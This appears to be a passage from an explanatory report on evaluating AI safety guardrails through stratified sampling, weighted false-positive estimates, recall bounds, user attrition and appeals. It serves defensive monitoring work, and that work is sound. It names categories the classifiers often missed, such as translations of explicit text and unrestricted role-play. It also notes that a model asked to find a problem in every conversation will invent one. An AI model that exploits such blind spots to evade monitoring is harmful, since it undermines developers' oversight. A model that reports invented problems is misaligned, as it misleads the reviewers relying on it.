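Suppose one in 1,000 conversations in the rare slice is harmful. Reviewers who read a random 0.1% of all traffic would see 2,000 conversations a month, and only about two of them would come from the slice.

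| What reviewers read | Conversations from the slice | Chance of finding a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all traffic for one month | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% of all traffic for one year | 24 | 2.4% |
| 500 from the slice in one month | 500 | 39% |
| 500 from the slice each month for three months | 1,500 | 78% |
| 500 from the slice each month for six months | 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling the slice separately needn't take more time. Instead of reading 2,000 conversations sampled from all traffic, reviewers can read 500 from the slice and 1,500 from everywhere else. This raises the standard error for the rest of the traffic by only about 15%.

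The sample now heavily overrepresents the slice, so to describe the whole service, the developer has to weight each slice by its true size, as with the score bands earlier.

Suppose reviewers find that the guardrail wrongly blocked 150 of the 500 conversations from the slice and 15 of the other 1,500. Without weighting, the false positive rate would appear to be about 8%. But each sampled conversation from the slice represents four in the full traffic, and each of the others represents 1,332. The guardrail therefore wrongly blocked an estimated 600 + 19,980 = 20,580 conversations, or about 1% of traffic. The developer should report this figure alongside the slice's own rate of 30%.

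Combining data from several months works only if the traffic and the guardrail stay much the same, so the developer should start a new count after updating the guardrail or the model. Deletion rules can also limit the use of old data. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and then deletes it in almost all cases. A developer with a similar rule can keep counts and labels for longer, but can't run a new guardrail on deleted conversations.

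Sampling by slice also raises a privacy objection. In the example, reviewers read 25% of the slice's conversations and only 0.075% of the others, so people in the slice are over 300 times as likely to have a conversation read. Having a model screen the conversations first could reduce the number that people read. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, so screening all 2,000 in the slice might cost about a dollar. If the model flagged 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would need to read only about 22 a month.

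Those error rates would have to hold in the slice, so people should still check a small random sample. The model also needs to be able to report that nothing is wrong. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even in ordinary conversations.

### Estimating what the guardrail misses

Tamkin and colleagues used a random sample of conversations to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and they compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

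In the clusters where the model and the classifiers disagreed, the classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

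In a rare slice, people can estimate how many harmful conversations the guardrail missed by reading a sample of those it allowed. Suppose they read all 600 conversations it blocked in a month and find one harmful. They also read a random 500 of the 1,400 it allowed and find none. By the exact limit described earlier, up to 0.6% of the allowed conversations, or about eight, could be harmful. The guardrail's recall could then be anywhere from 11% to 100%. If every month for six months gave the same results, the combined data would raise the lower limit to 42%.

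### When blocked users leave

A guardrail also changes the traffic that developers use to judge it. Suppose 2,000 people in the slice each have one conversation a month, the guardrail wrongly blocks 30% of them, and half of those it blocks never return. The slice then shrinks by 15% a month, to about 750 conversations after six months and 280 after a year. If the usage report omits slices with fewer than 200 conversations, this one disappears from it after 15 months. The overall false positive rate falls slightly because fewer of the affected people are left.

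These rates are invented, but a provider can measure the real effect by comparing how often blocked and unblocked users return. The false positive rate within the slice may fall too, since people whose wording gets past the guardrail are more likely to stay. A developer could mistake this drop for an improvement in the guardrail. If the next classifier trains on recent traffic, it will have fewer harmless examples from the slice and may make more mistakes there. Rerouting also removes evidence of how the new model would have handled the requests, because the logs contain another model's answers.

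To detect the loss, a developer can compare a slice's share of traffic before and after the guardrail started. Other events can also change this share. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after its launch, so a drop in biology use wouldn't prove that the safeguards had driven biologists away. The developer should also keep a fixed set of labelled examples from the slice, with users' permission, so that the classifier's training data doesn't shrink along with the traffic.

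For mild hazards, the developer can let a small random share of blocked requests through and check the results. For serious hazards, reviewers should label the blocked requests without letting the model answer them.

### Appeals and vetted access

Blocked users can provide some of the missing labels if they have a way to appeal. A reviewer who knows the slice still has to check each appeal, because someone with harmful intent can claim that a request was harmless.

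Appeals are a poor way to count mistakes, because some users are more likely to appeal than others. In the example, the guardrail wrongly blocked 600 conversations in the slice and 19,980 elsewhere. If users appeal 1% of the wrongly blocked conversations in the slice and 5% of those elsewhere, the developer receives six appeals from the slice and 999 from elsewhere. The slice has 2.9% of the wrongly blocked conversations but only 0.6% of the appeals. Offering appeals in the slice's own language should reduce this gap. Developers can use appeals to learn what kinds of mistakes occur and random samples to estimate how common they are.

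Vetted access programs, such as Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, can provide examples of legitimate work that the public guardrail would block. With participants' permission, a developer could run the public classifier on their conversations without blocking anything, then have experts label a sample. This would give a false positive rate for professional requests, though students and patients may phrase the same questions differently. The sample would be of little use for estimating recall, because vetted users should make very few harmful requests.
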